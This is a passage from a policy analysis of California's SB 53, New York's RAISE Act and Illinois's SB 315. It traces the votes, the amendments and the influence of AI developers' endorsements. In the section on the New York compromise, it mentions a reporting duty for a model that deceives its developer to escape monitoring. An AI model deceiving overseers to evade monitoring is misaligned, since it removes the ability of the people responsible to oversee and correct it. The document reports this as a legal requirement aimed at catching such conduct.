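OpenAI came closest to opposing SB 53. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking him to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Most frontier developers had already signed the EU code, which, according to Transformer, required them to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. Lehane's proposal would therefore have excused those developers from having to publish their frameworks,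 which was the main point of SB 53.

OpenAI presented this as a way to avoid conflicting rules. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage called that disingenuous because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it mainly wanted fewer bills. OpenAI did not get the exemption it proposed. The final law lets the California Office of Emergency Services recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's, but not the EU code. Trade groups had also complained about differing state and federal rules, so this provision may have been a response to them rather than to OpenAI.

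Google took no public position, the Public Press reported. After Newsom signed the law, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But Meta had launched a super PAC in California during the summer. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. According to Transformer, Meta's group and another backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman aimed to discourage AI regulation.

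The trade groups were more openly critical. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, these last three thanked Wiener for his recent changes and then listed what they still disliked:

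- The full duties depended on a company's revenue, although a small developer such as China's DeepSeek could also build a dangerous model. The working group had warned against this kind of threshold.
- Developers had to justify the parts of their documents that they redacted.
- Developers had to send the state a summary of internal risk assessments every three months, and hackers might steal those summaries.
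- The bill created special whistleblower rules for a single industry.
- A company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and the groups wanted at least 60 days to correct violations.

Newsom had made the first complaint himself about SB 1047, and it was stronger now that his own experts agreed with it, but he signed SB 53 anyway. The trade groups didn't get their 60-day grace period. Legislators had already removed the audits and most of the penalty, and they passed the text of 5 September without further concessions.

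At the September hearing, the committee's Republican vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He replied that he couldn't speak for them and noted that they hadn't come. They may have been satisfied with the amendments or preferred to let their trade groups criticise the bill. Either way, Newsom did not face a public campaign like the one OpenAI, Google and Meta had joined in 2024.

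### The votes before and after the endorsement

Sources give different counts for the Assembly's final vote. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists 59–7, the Public Press reported 57–7, and the Legislature's floor analysis gives 45–7 but notes that the roll call was not yet available. LegiScan's figure is probably right, because it comes from the completed roll call and Assembly members can add their votes after the first count. The other votes in the table, except the one in May, also come from LegiScan.

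| Date in 2025 | Body | State of the bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate | CalCompute and whistleblower protection | 37–0 |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | Disclosure duties, with audits added | 10–0 |
| 29 August | Assembly appropriations committee | Audits removed | 11–1 |
| 8 September | | Anthropic endorses the bill | |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee | Final text | 12–1 |
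| 12 September | Assembly | Final text | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate | Final text | 29–8 |

The bill got 59 votes in the Assembly, where it needed 41, and 29 in the Senate, where it needed 21. Anthropic's endorsement was necessary only if it won over at least 19 of those Assembly members or nine of those senators. That is very unlikely, because the Assembly committees had approved the disclosure duties almost unanimously before the company endorsed the bill.

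A comparison with SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. The Senate gave that bill final approval by 29–9, almost the same vote as on SB 53, although SB 53 was much weaker and had a frontier developer's clear support. The Assembly vote improved from 48–16 to 59–7, but elections had changed the membership of both chambers and the later bill was milder, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with Anthropic.

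Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 passed both chambers with enough votes to override a veto (54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). But legislators who vote for a bill may not be willing to override a governor of their own party, so the outcome still depended on Newsom.

### Whether the endorsement changed Newsom's decision

Newsom had until mid-October to decide, so Anthropic's statement came early enough to influence him. He had good reason to care about it. His veto message on SB 1047 had begun with the number of leading AI companies in California, and trade groups were again telling him that a safety bill would burden these companies. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and would have to obey the law. It told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and its main competitors already did, and that without the law companies might cut back their safety work to compete. The bill's sponsors could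 make the same argument, but without the experience of running such a company.

Newsom also wanted to show that he had listened to the industry. While the bill was on his desk, he said, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." Anthropic's support made the first half of that claim easier to believe. The company was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters.

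Yet Newsom had other reasons to sign. He had asked for expert advice when he vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 followed much of it. Rejecting SB 53 would have meant explaining why he disagreed with a panel he had chosen himself. His administration had also negotiated over the final amendments, so he could address objections before the bill reached him. Politics may have helped too. Transformer noted that the law could raise his national profile if he ran for president in 2028, although he also needed donations from the technology industry.

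Anthropic seems to have thought Newsom was already sympathetic. When it urged California to pass the bill, it also praised his leadership on AI and described SB 53 as an application of his working group's approach. Companies often flatter governors, so this is only slight evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic was trying to support an agreement Newsom had helped shape rather than change his mind.

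Shortly before the endorsement, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he was about 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. He said this after the audits were dropped from the bill but before the amendments of 5 September. If 75% was the bill's chance without Anthropic's endorsement, and the endorsement raised it to 85% (an invented figure), the probability that the endorsement was necessary is 0.10 / 0.85, or about 12%. Even if the endorsement had made the bill certain to become law, the probability would be only 25%.

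Ball's forecast is one person's guess, which isn't enough to establish how much the endorsement mattered. He may have expected Anthropic to support the bill, in which case his forecast already included part of the endorsement's effect, and the bill's chances without it were lower than he estimated. But he also made the forecast before amendments that made the bill easier for Newsom to accept. The amendments and the endorsement came three days apart, so the timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

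In the Lawfare interview, three weeks after the signing, Wiener credited the working group, saying he had waited for its report and then added its "really solid recommendations" to his bill. He never mentioned Anthropic's endorsement. This is weak evidence, because the interviewers didn't ask him about it and a politician might not want to credit a company that his law regulates. But Wiener knew better than almost anyone what it had taken to get the bill signed, and he spent much of the interview explaining why the second attempt went better than the first.

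The working group's advice explains less about the bill's details. The group had recommended independent evaluation and protection for contractors, and had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, but the final law departs from its advice on all three. If Newsom had mainly wanted to carry out the report, his staff might have defended the audits. The departures suggest that he and Wiener also wanted a bill the industry would tolerate, and that to get one they gave up provisions the experts had supported.

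The working group also had some connection to Anthropic, at least in hindsight. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help the company pursue its public mission. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026). Both appointments came after SB 53 became law, and nothing suggests that he was working for the company when he helped write the report. But they do show that Anthropic and one of the report's leaders had similar enough views to work together, which makes it less surprising that the company liked a bill based on the report.

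Anthropic's opposition might have mattered more than its support. If it had joined the trade groups in opposing the bill in September, Newsom would have had to sign a bill that no frontier developer publicly supported and that the most safety-minded of them rejected. The bill's supporters could no longer have argued that responsible companies had nothing to fear. Suppose the endorsement raised the chance of a signature to 85% and opposition would have cut it to 50%, again an invented figure. Given that the bill was signed, the probability that Anthropic's opposition would have stopped it is then 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. On these numbers, Wiener had good reason to keep the company on his side.

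Newsom had less need of a public endorsement because the silence of the other large developers may have helped him just as much. After legislators removed the liability rules and audits, Google, Meta and OpenAI let SB 53 reach him without a public campaign like the one against SB 1047. Those concessions probably lowered his political risk more than one company's praise did, because they reduced opposition from several companies.

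### The law in force since January 2026

The law took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework, review it at least once a year, and explain any important change within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. If it breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue it for a penalty.

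A developer risks more by writing a detailed framework than a vague one, because detailed promises give the attorney general something definite to enforce. Wiener told the Lawfare hosts that the law doesn't dictate what companies must do about safety. He said that a company with no safety policy could comply by saying so, though he expected the public reaction to discourage this. His reading seems too lenient for the largest developers, since the committee's analysis describes a duty to write, implement and comply with a framework.

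Wiener predicted "pretty good compliance". He expected most disputes to concern redactions, because the law lets companies black out trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must give a reason for doing so and keep the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the law gives the attorney general no right to inspect the unredacted version, according to the Public Press. It also doesn't let private citizens sue, which Wiener acknowledged makes enforcement harder.

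Outsiders will have trouble telling how well the law works. California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, whistleblower complaints to the attorney general or summaries of internal risk assessments. The first official figures will come from anonymised reports that the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must send to the legislature from 1 January 2027. Those reports will combine companies' information, so they may show how many incidents were reported but not which developers reported them. They would also omit any incident that a developer wrongly failed to report.

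The clearest evidence that the law had changed a company's behaviour would be a developer that wanted to abandon its safety framework or stop publishing risk assessments but couldn't. Anthropic said it supported the bill partly to prevent such a retreat.

The published frameworks could also matter in court, even though SB 53 creates no new liability for catastrophes. Transformer suggested that judges and juries might use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If most developers test their models for a particular danger and one doesn't, a victim's lawyers could point to the difference. This would indirectly restore a weaker version of part of what SB 1047 had tried to write into law.

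The law's effect outside California appeared sooner. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Within three months, New York's governor was using its text to rewrite her state's bill. The late cuts therefore mattered more than they had first seemed to, because other states could copy the version without audits.

The law creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only once legislators provide the money. The consortium's report is due by January 2027. Economic Security California Action had championed the idea since SB 1047, and legislators left it unchanged throughout the summer. Teri Olle, the group's director, told the September hearing that CalCompute had almost universal support. It was easy to support because it placed no duties on AI companies and did not yet commit the state to paying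 for any computers.

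## New York's RAISE Act: passed first, rewritten before signature

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. No frontier developer had endorsed the RAISE Act when it passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with California's. OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support after that agreement, so their support did not get the bill through the legislature and probably did not get it signed. The industry's influence on Hochul's choice of text is less clear.

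### What the legislature passed

Two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. In New York, a sponsor is a legislator who carries a bill, known in California as its author. Bores gave the leading AI companies an early draft in autumn 2024 and another that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said some groups responded in detail, while venture capital groups in California offered no edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

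Bores originally wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, required an independent audit every year and protected employees and contractors who warned about critical harm. The sponsors removed both provisions on 9 June, three days before the vote. The audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Bores's office thought state labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

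The text that legislators passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither provision. In *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley nonetheless attributes both losses to the later deal with Hochul.

That text covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a large model is used to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The attorney general could ask to see a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol.

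Two provisions went well beyond SB 53, which California enacted later. One banned a developer from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, a company that discovers such a risk must disclose it but may still release the model. The other provision required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. A theft of model weights, for example, counted if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

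### Votes, supporters and developers in June

The Senate passed the bill 58–1 and the Assembly passed it 119–22, according to Longterm Wiki's online reference page *S6953B / A6453B*. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* also describes the Senate vote as nearly unanimous. The bill received 26 more votes than the 32 it needed in the Senate and 43 more than the 76 it needed in the Assembly.

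Most of the organised support came from outside the large companies. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received favoured the bill. The writers included AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent experts. Labour groups and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also backed the bill.

Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favoured the bill and 8% opposed it. Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025, according to *NEW POLL*, an article by the firm's head, Matthew Shelter (2025). The article appeared as sponsored content three days before the vote, and it doesn't name a client or give the wording of the question. Shelter had worked for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee for many years. He summarises the bill as making companies test for dangers such as disruption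 of the power grid, which few people would oppose if they heard no argument against it. The poll is decent evidence that voters liked the idea, but it doesn't show that they knew about the bill or would punish Hochul for changing it.

After the bill passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company had given feedback on it and that it had improved, but that some concerns remained. He thought key definitions were too broad or unclear and 72 hours was too little time to report incidents. He also worried that developers might not get a chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state took action, and warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies", as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported.

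Bores replied that the bill could hardly threaten small companies because it applied only to those spending more than $100 million on computing. The bill's text supports him on that point. He also said that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Clark's complaint about the deadline repeated one Anthropic had made about SB 1047.

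There is no record of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI endorsing the bill in June either. Public opposition came mainly from industry groups. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and some model providers, wrote to legislative leaders on 10 June that the bill would undermine New York's role in AI innovation. After the vote, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Hochul to veto the bill.

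Developers' endorsements clearly played no part in passing the bill, and any influence developers had at this stage was on its text. They had commented on drafts, and the sponsors had dropped the audits and whistleblower protections just before the vote. Nobody has publicly said who asked for those cuts. The cuts may have helped the bill pass, but its wide margins suggest that it would have passed without them.

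### The governor's power to rewrite a bill

New York gives its governor unusual control over a bill after it passes. By convention, the legislature waits to send her a bill until she asks for it, so she can put off a controversial decision until the end of the year. She can also negotiate changes, called chapter amendments, with legislative leaders and the sponsor. She then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second one containing the changes. According to a June 2025 explainer by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, no rule forces legislators to pass the second bill, but they had never broken such a deal. Governor Hochul was using chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors.

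The June votes are weaker evidence of support than California's votes on SB 1047, because a New York legislator with doubts about the RAISE Act could vote for it and rely on Hochul to soften it. California legislators had to assume that the governor might sign the bill as they passed it.

The wait also gave lobbyists six months to try to influence Hochul. Transformer found in October that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and bought more than $100,000 of digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Google alone had shown the group's advertisements against the RAISE Act more than six million times. The group also texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose the bill.

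Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted an event on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill and had apparently also lobbied against SB 1047, held a fundraiser for her, as did the trade group Tech:NYC. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that his sources suggested Hochul had delayed her decision to get as much as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations did not affect government decisions.

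The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December, according to Plural's *S 6953* (2025). That week she sent back a draft that crossed out the entire text and replaced it with California's law, almost word for word. Lapowsky first reported this in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, quoting a source who described the message to legislators as "Take it or leave it."

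Legislators did not want to simply copy a law they considered too weak. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto looked likely if the draft was Hochul's final offer. Field (2025) reported in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 parents wrote to her on 12 December asking her to sign the bill without changes. According to the letter, some had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media.

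### What the sponsors saved and lost

The two sides reached a compromise by 19 December. It kept California's text as the base and added back a few of New York's stricter terms.

| Provision | Passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
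| Distilled models | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Not specifically covered | Not specifically covered |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable only after death or injury |
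| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour deadline is less valuable than it sounds because developers now have to report fewer kinds of incidents. Most of the events on the amended list involve death, injury or large-scale damage. One important exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But New York gave up the early warning it would have had from reports of stolen model weights.

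Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, confirmed that the sponsors regarded any theft of model weights as a serious enough warning sign to report. The Public Press also writes that Gounardes drafted the June clause on theft to avoid a flaw in California's law, but California did not add the condition about death or injury until September, after New York's legislature had voted.

The sponsors' most important gain may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that regulates cybersecurity at financial firms. Large developers must register with the office and fund its running costs. It can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's law gives no agency such broad power. If the office uses this power, New York could restore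 some of the lost disclosure duties without another legislative vote, although it could hardly restore the ban on unsafe releases by regulation.

Two small wording changes also survived the negotiations. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that developers must explain how they will "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had said "approach", and must describe their measures in "detail". These changes leave developers less room to protect themselves with vague frameworks.

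According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the sponsors introduced the amendments in early January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under its terms, the original act was to take effect 90 days after she signed it, on about 19 March. Unless another measure delayed it, the stricter June text was technically in force for about a week.

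### When OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support

OpenAI and Anthropic made their supportive statements when the bill was signed. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both companies told the New York Times it was good to have similar laws in two large states. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction".

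The companies made these statements after the new text had been agreed, and they praised its similarity to California's law. Neither is on record as publicly asking Hochul to sign the June version. The claim that their support was pivotal fails what Collier calls a hoop test, because Hochul had already settled the terms on which she would sign. The companies could have privately promised her their support earlier, but there is no evidence that they did.

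Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September may have mattered more. When Hochul proposed copying that law, she knew that a frontier developer had publicly supported nearly identical requirements, and that all the largest developers would have to meet them in California from January. She could assume, without seeking new endorsements, that they would accept the text.

A prediction market gives a rough idea of the bill's chances before the companies spoke. On 8 December, the day before the legislature delivered the bill to Hochul, the market gave it an 80% chance of becoming law, according to the online post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. Even if the companies' later support had made the law certain, the probability that this support was necessary would be only 20% (100% minus 80%). But the market counted a heavily weakened bill as a success, and traders may have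 expected Hochul to give the companies what they wanted. The estimate therefore applies to whether New York would get some law, not the specific one its legislature had passed.

### Whether developers imposed the terms

Hochul's signature depended on changes to the bill. She wrote in her approval memo that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". After describing the changes that legislators had accepted, she added, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul made such agreements on many bills, but the memo is still strong evidence that she would not have signed the June text unamended. It doesn't show that developers chose the terms.

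There is some evidence that they did. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that AI companies and startups, which it doesn't name, had been urging major changes to the bill and suggesting that it follow SB 53 more closely. Hochul then proposed those changes. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her draft removed key provisions that the industry opposed. In the same week, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's draft told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is a guess by someone unhappy with the draft, but a governor facing re-election had reason to worry about a group with more than $100 million to spend.

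Gounardes mainly described pressure from investors. He told the Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendments, and that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups worked in a "tag-team". Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies but does not train frontier models, so pressure from it differs from a frontier developer withholding consent, even if both want the same amendments.

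Gounardes confirmed that Governor Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach on the decisive point. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he said. He was one of the negotiators, so his account deserves more weight than an anonymous observer's. But it doesn't explain why her office was so firm, and he may not have known what companies had told her in private.

Hochul's proposal also went further than some of the industry had asked. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, but Hochul's draft kept none of them. If she had only been following the trade group's wishes, she would probably have kept them. Copying all of SB 53 makes more sense if she wanted the two states to have the same rules, but it would also make sense if she was trying to please companies more powerful than Tech:NYC's typical members.

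Hochul had her own reasons to want New York's rules to match California's. When she signed the law, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. California had already enacted SB 53 and companies were preparing to comply with it, so they could hardly claim that the same rules would drive them out of New York. Matching rules also weakened the complaint that state laws were becoming a confusing patchwork, which helped when President Trump was moving to override them by executive order. These were good reasons to use SB 53 as a base, but they don't explain why Hochul at first refused to add anything to it.

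The final terms suggest that developers did not dictate them. New York kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had criticised in June and set a maximum penalty for repeat violations three times as high as California's. It also made large developers pay for a regulator with broad powers to write new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support anyway. They were evidently willing to accept more than they would have chosen, so Hochul could probably have kept somewhat more of the June text without losing their support. Keeping the ban on unsafe releases might have lost it, because the ban could have stopped a company from selling a model on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

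The most plausible explanation is that Hochul preferred a text that had already been through a fight with the industry, partly because it would spare her a similar one. If so, the developers' acceptance was important to the outcome, but no particular endorsement was necessary. If every large developer had opposed SB 53 to the end, its text would have been a much less attractive model for New York.

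Developers also influenced New York's law indirectly, because Hochul copied the version of SB 53 that companies had helped to soften. The Public Press estimated that the provisions New York took from SB 53 are about 95% identical to California's wording. New York narrowed its reporting rule by copying 12 lines, which made most incidents reportable only after harm. Hochul treated California's compromise as the starting point and left the New York sponsors to argue for each addition, so opponents of early reporting did not have to win the argument again in Albany.

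Outside advocates still claimed a victory. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and had published the parents' letter, congratulated the sponsors on standing up to "Big Tech". Its claim is fair insofar as a law was enacted despite calls for a veto from the Chamber of Progress and others. But the parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature passed it, and the final text left out most of what they wanted.

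One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and Hochul's first draft, because California already imposed the same duties on the same companies. That argument applies less to the final law, because New York will still have its own regulator and power to punish violations if California's attorney general is slow to enforce SB 53 or California's legislature weakens it.

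## Audit laws of 2026: Illinois, California and the Massachusetts proposal

California legislators removed third-party audits from SB 53 in August 2025. Nine months later, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual audits of frontier developers. California enacted two milder audit laws in September 2026, and the Massachusetts Senate has proposed outside checks every four months. Anthropic reportedly supported all of these measures. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill but opposes the Massachusetts one.

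The two companies' support probably didn't decide whether Illinois passed a law, but it may have helped keep the audits in it. The Massachusetts proposal is a harder test of what advocates can win when developers disagree, and it was still unresolved at the start of October.

### What Illinois requires

Most of SB 315 resembled earlier state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, after California's and New York's. It uses the same size thresholds as those laws, and its reporting deadline and maximum penalties match New York's.

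The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

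The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe, as Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, pointed out in a report carried by WTOP. A developer could promise to take four precautions, take all four and pass its audit, yet still release something dangerous. The audit also gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague. But someone outside the company will check claims that the public now has to take on trust.

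Sources disagree about when the Illinois law starts because its duties begin at different times. WTOP gives 1 January 2028, while LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives 1 January 2027. Under the statute, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay fees from 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The duty to report incidents has no separate start date, so it apparently applies from 2027. The extra year makes little difference to frameworks, since California already requires them from the same companies, but no developer has to hire an auditor until 2028.

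### How the bill passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments to SB 315 on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan. Governor JB Pritzker said that day that he would sign it, WIRED reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He signed it on 6 July.

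WTOP reported that Wisor was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. Legislators also had their own interest in audits. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the House, had a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, that also provided for audits of large frontier developers.

Four parties asked for changes in the final days before the Senate vote, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. They were the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Senate Republicans. The resulting amendments:

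- set qualifications for auditors and specified what an audit should include
- protected developers' proprietary information
- moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028
- added requirements to the safety framework
- made large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees
- clarified that the bill created no civil liability.

Schweikert doesn't say who requested which change. The origin of the auditor qualifications is clearest. On 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, and the new wording followed a week later. Curran then became a co-sponsor. The fees pay for the emergency agency's work, so the agency probably asked for them. Anthropic would benefit from the confidentiality rules and the extra year, but so would every other large developer.

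OpenAI accepted the audits before legislators made these changes. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), published on 20 May, reported that the company had endorsed the bill the previous week. Edly-Allen filed the second amendment on 19 May. OpenAI therefore can't have endorsed the bill in exchange for the later concessions, unless Edly-Allen had privately promised them beforehand.

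### The objections to audits

Trade groups opposed the bill even though two of the largest developers supported it. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Andreessen Horowitz, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

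Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had advertised against New York's bill, made a similar complaint. He said no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

These critics had a point about standards. The statute tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on what those are for AI safety. Two auditors could disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied" with a loosely worded framework. The problem would be worse if auditors had to decide how dangerous a model was. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is closer to ordinary auditing. Wisor expected developers to consider both the big accounting firms and specialist research groups such as METR for the job.

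The argument that audits would hurt small companies is weaker. NetChoice's *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked legislators to at least remove the audits and warned that compliance costs would fall hardest on startups. Kudon likewise said that startups would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. But only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit. Kudon replied that this would soon not be much money in such a fast-growing industry, and that companies adapting other developers' models might meet the definition of a frontier developer. The requirement could therefore eventually cover more companies, but any company above the revenue threshold can presumably afford an auditor.

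### Whether the endorsements mattered in Illinois

SB 315 received 22 more votes than it needed in the Senate and 50 more in the House. These margins are less informative than those for SB 53 because OpenAI endorsed the bill in the same week as the first committee vote on the amended version, so no earlier vote shows how much support it had without the endorsement. Some Republicans might have been less willing to vote yes if every developer had opposed the bill.

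Even so, Illinois would probably have passed some version of the law. California's and New York's legislatures had already approved stricter bills without clear support from most large developers, and Democrats controlled both chambers in Illinois. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Politico that the question in these states was never whether they would regulate AI but "what kind" of regulation they would adopt. A developer that endorses a bill for that reason is responding to a law that is already likely, much like the businesses in Broockman's study that came to support Medicare late.

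The audit requirement was more at risk. Legislators had removed audits from both earlier state bills, and the trade groups were asking Illinois to do the same. When Kudon complained about the lack of accredited auditors, Didech said the companies' support showed that they could and would work under the bill. This is the most direct evidence in any of the American cases that a sponsor used developers' endorsements to defend a particular provision.

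Didech had other reasons for keeping the audits. He said House lawyers and a working group of legislators had looked into whether suitable auditors existed, and had found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms. "We were comfortable keeping it in the bill," he said, as quoted in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That research might have been enough to keep the audits in the bill even if the companies had stayed silent.

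The Illinois audit requirement probably benefited more from OpenAI not campaigning against it than from OpenAI's praise for the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico he would have predicted that OpenAI would push Illinois to copy California and New York and leave out audits. He has often criticised the company, which subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, so his surprise is good evidence that its position had changed. If OpenAI had done what he predicted, a company whose support legislators valued would have been asking them to drop the audits, and it could have made the attractive argument that all three states should have the same rules.

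### The rival liability bill and OpenAI's new strategy

A month before endorsing SB 315, OpenAI backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444. That bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, Fortune (2026) reported. The shield would have covered cases where a model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

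Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". According to WIRED, Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account, which described the shield as the bill's main effect. But disavowing the shield made OpenAI's later endorsement of SB 315 easier to believe.

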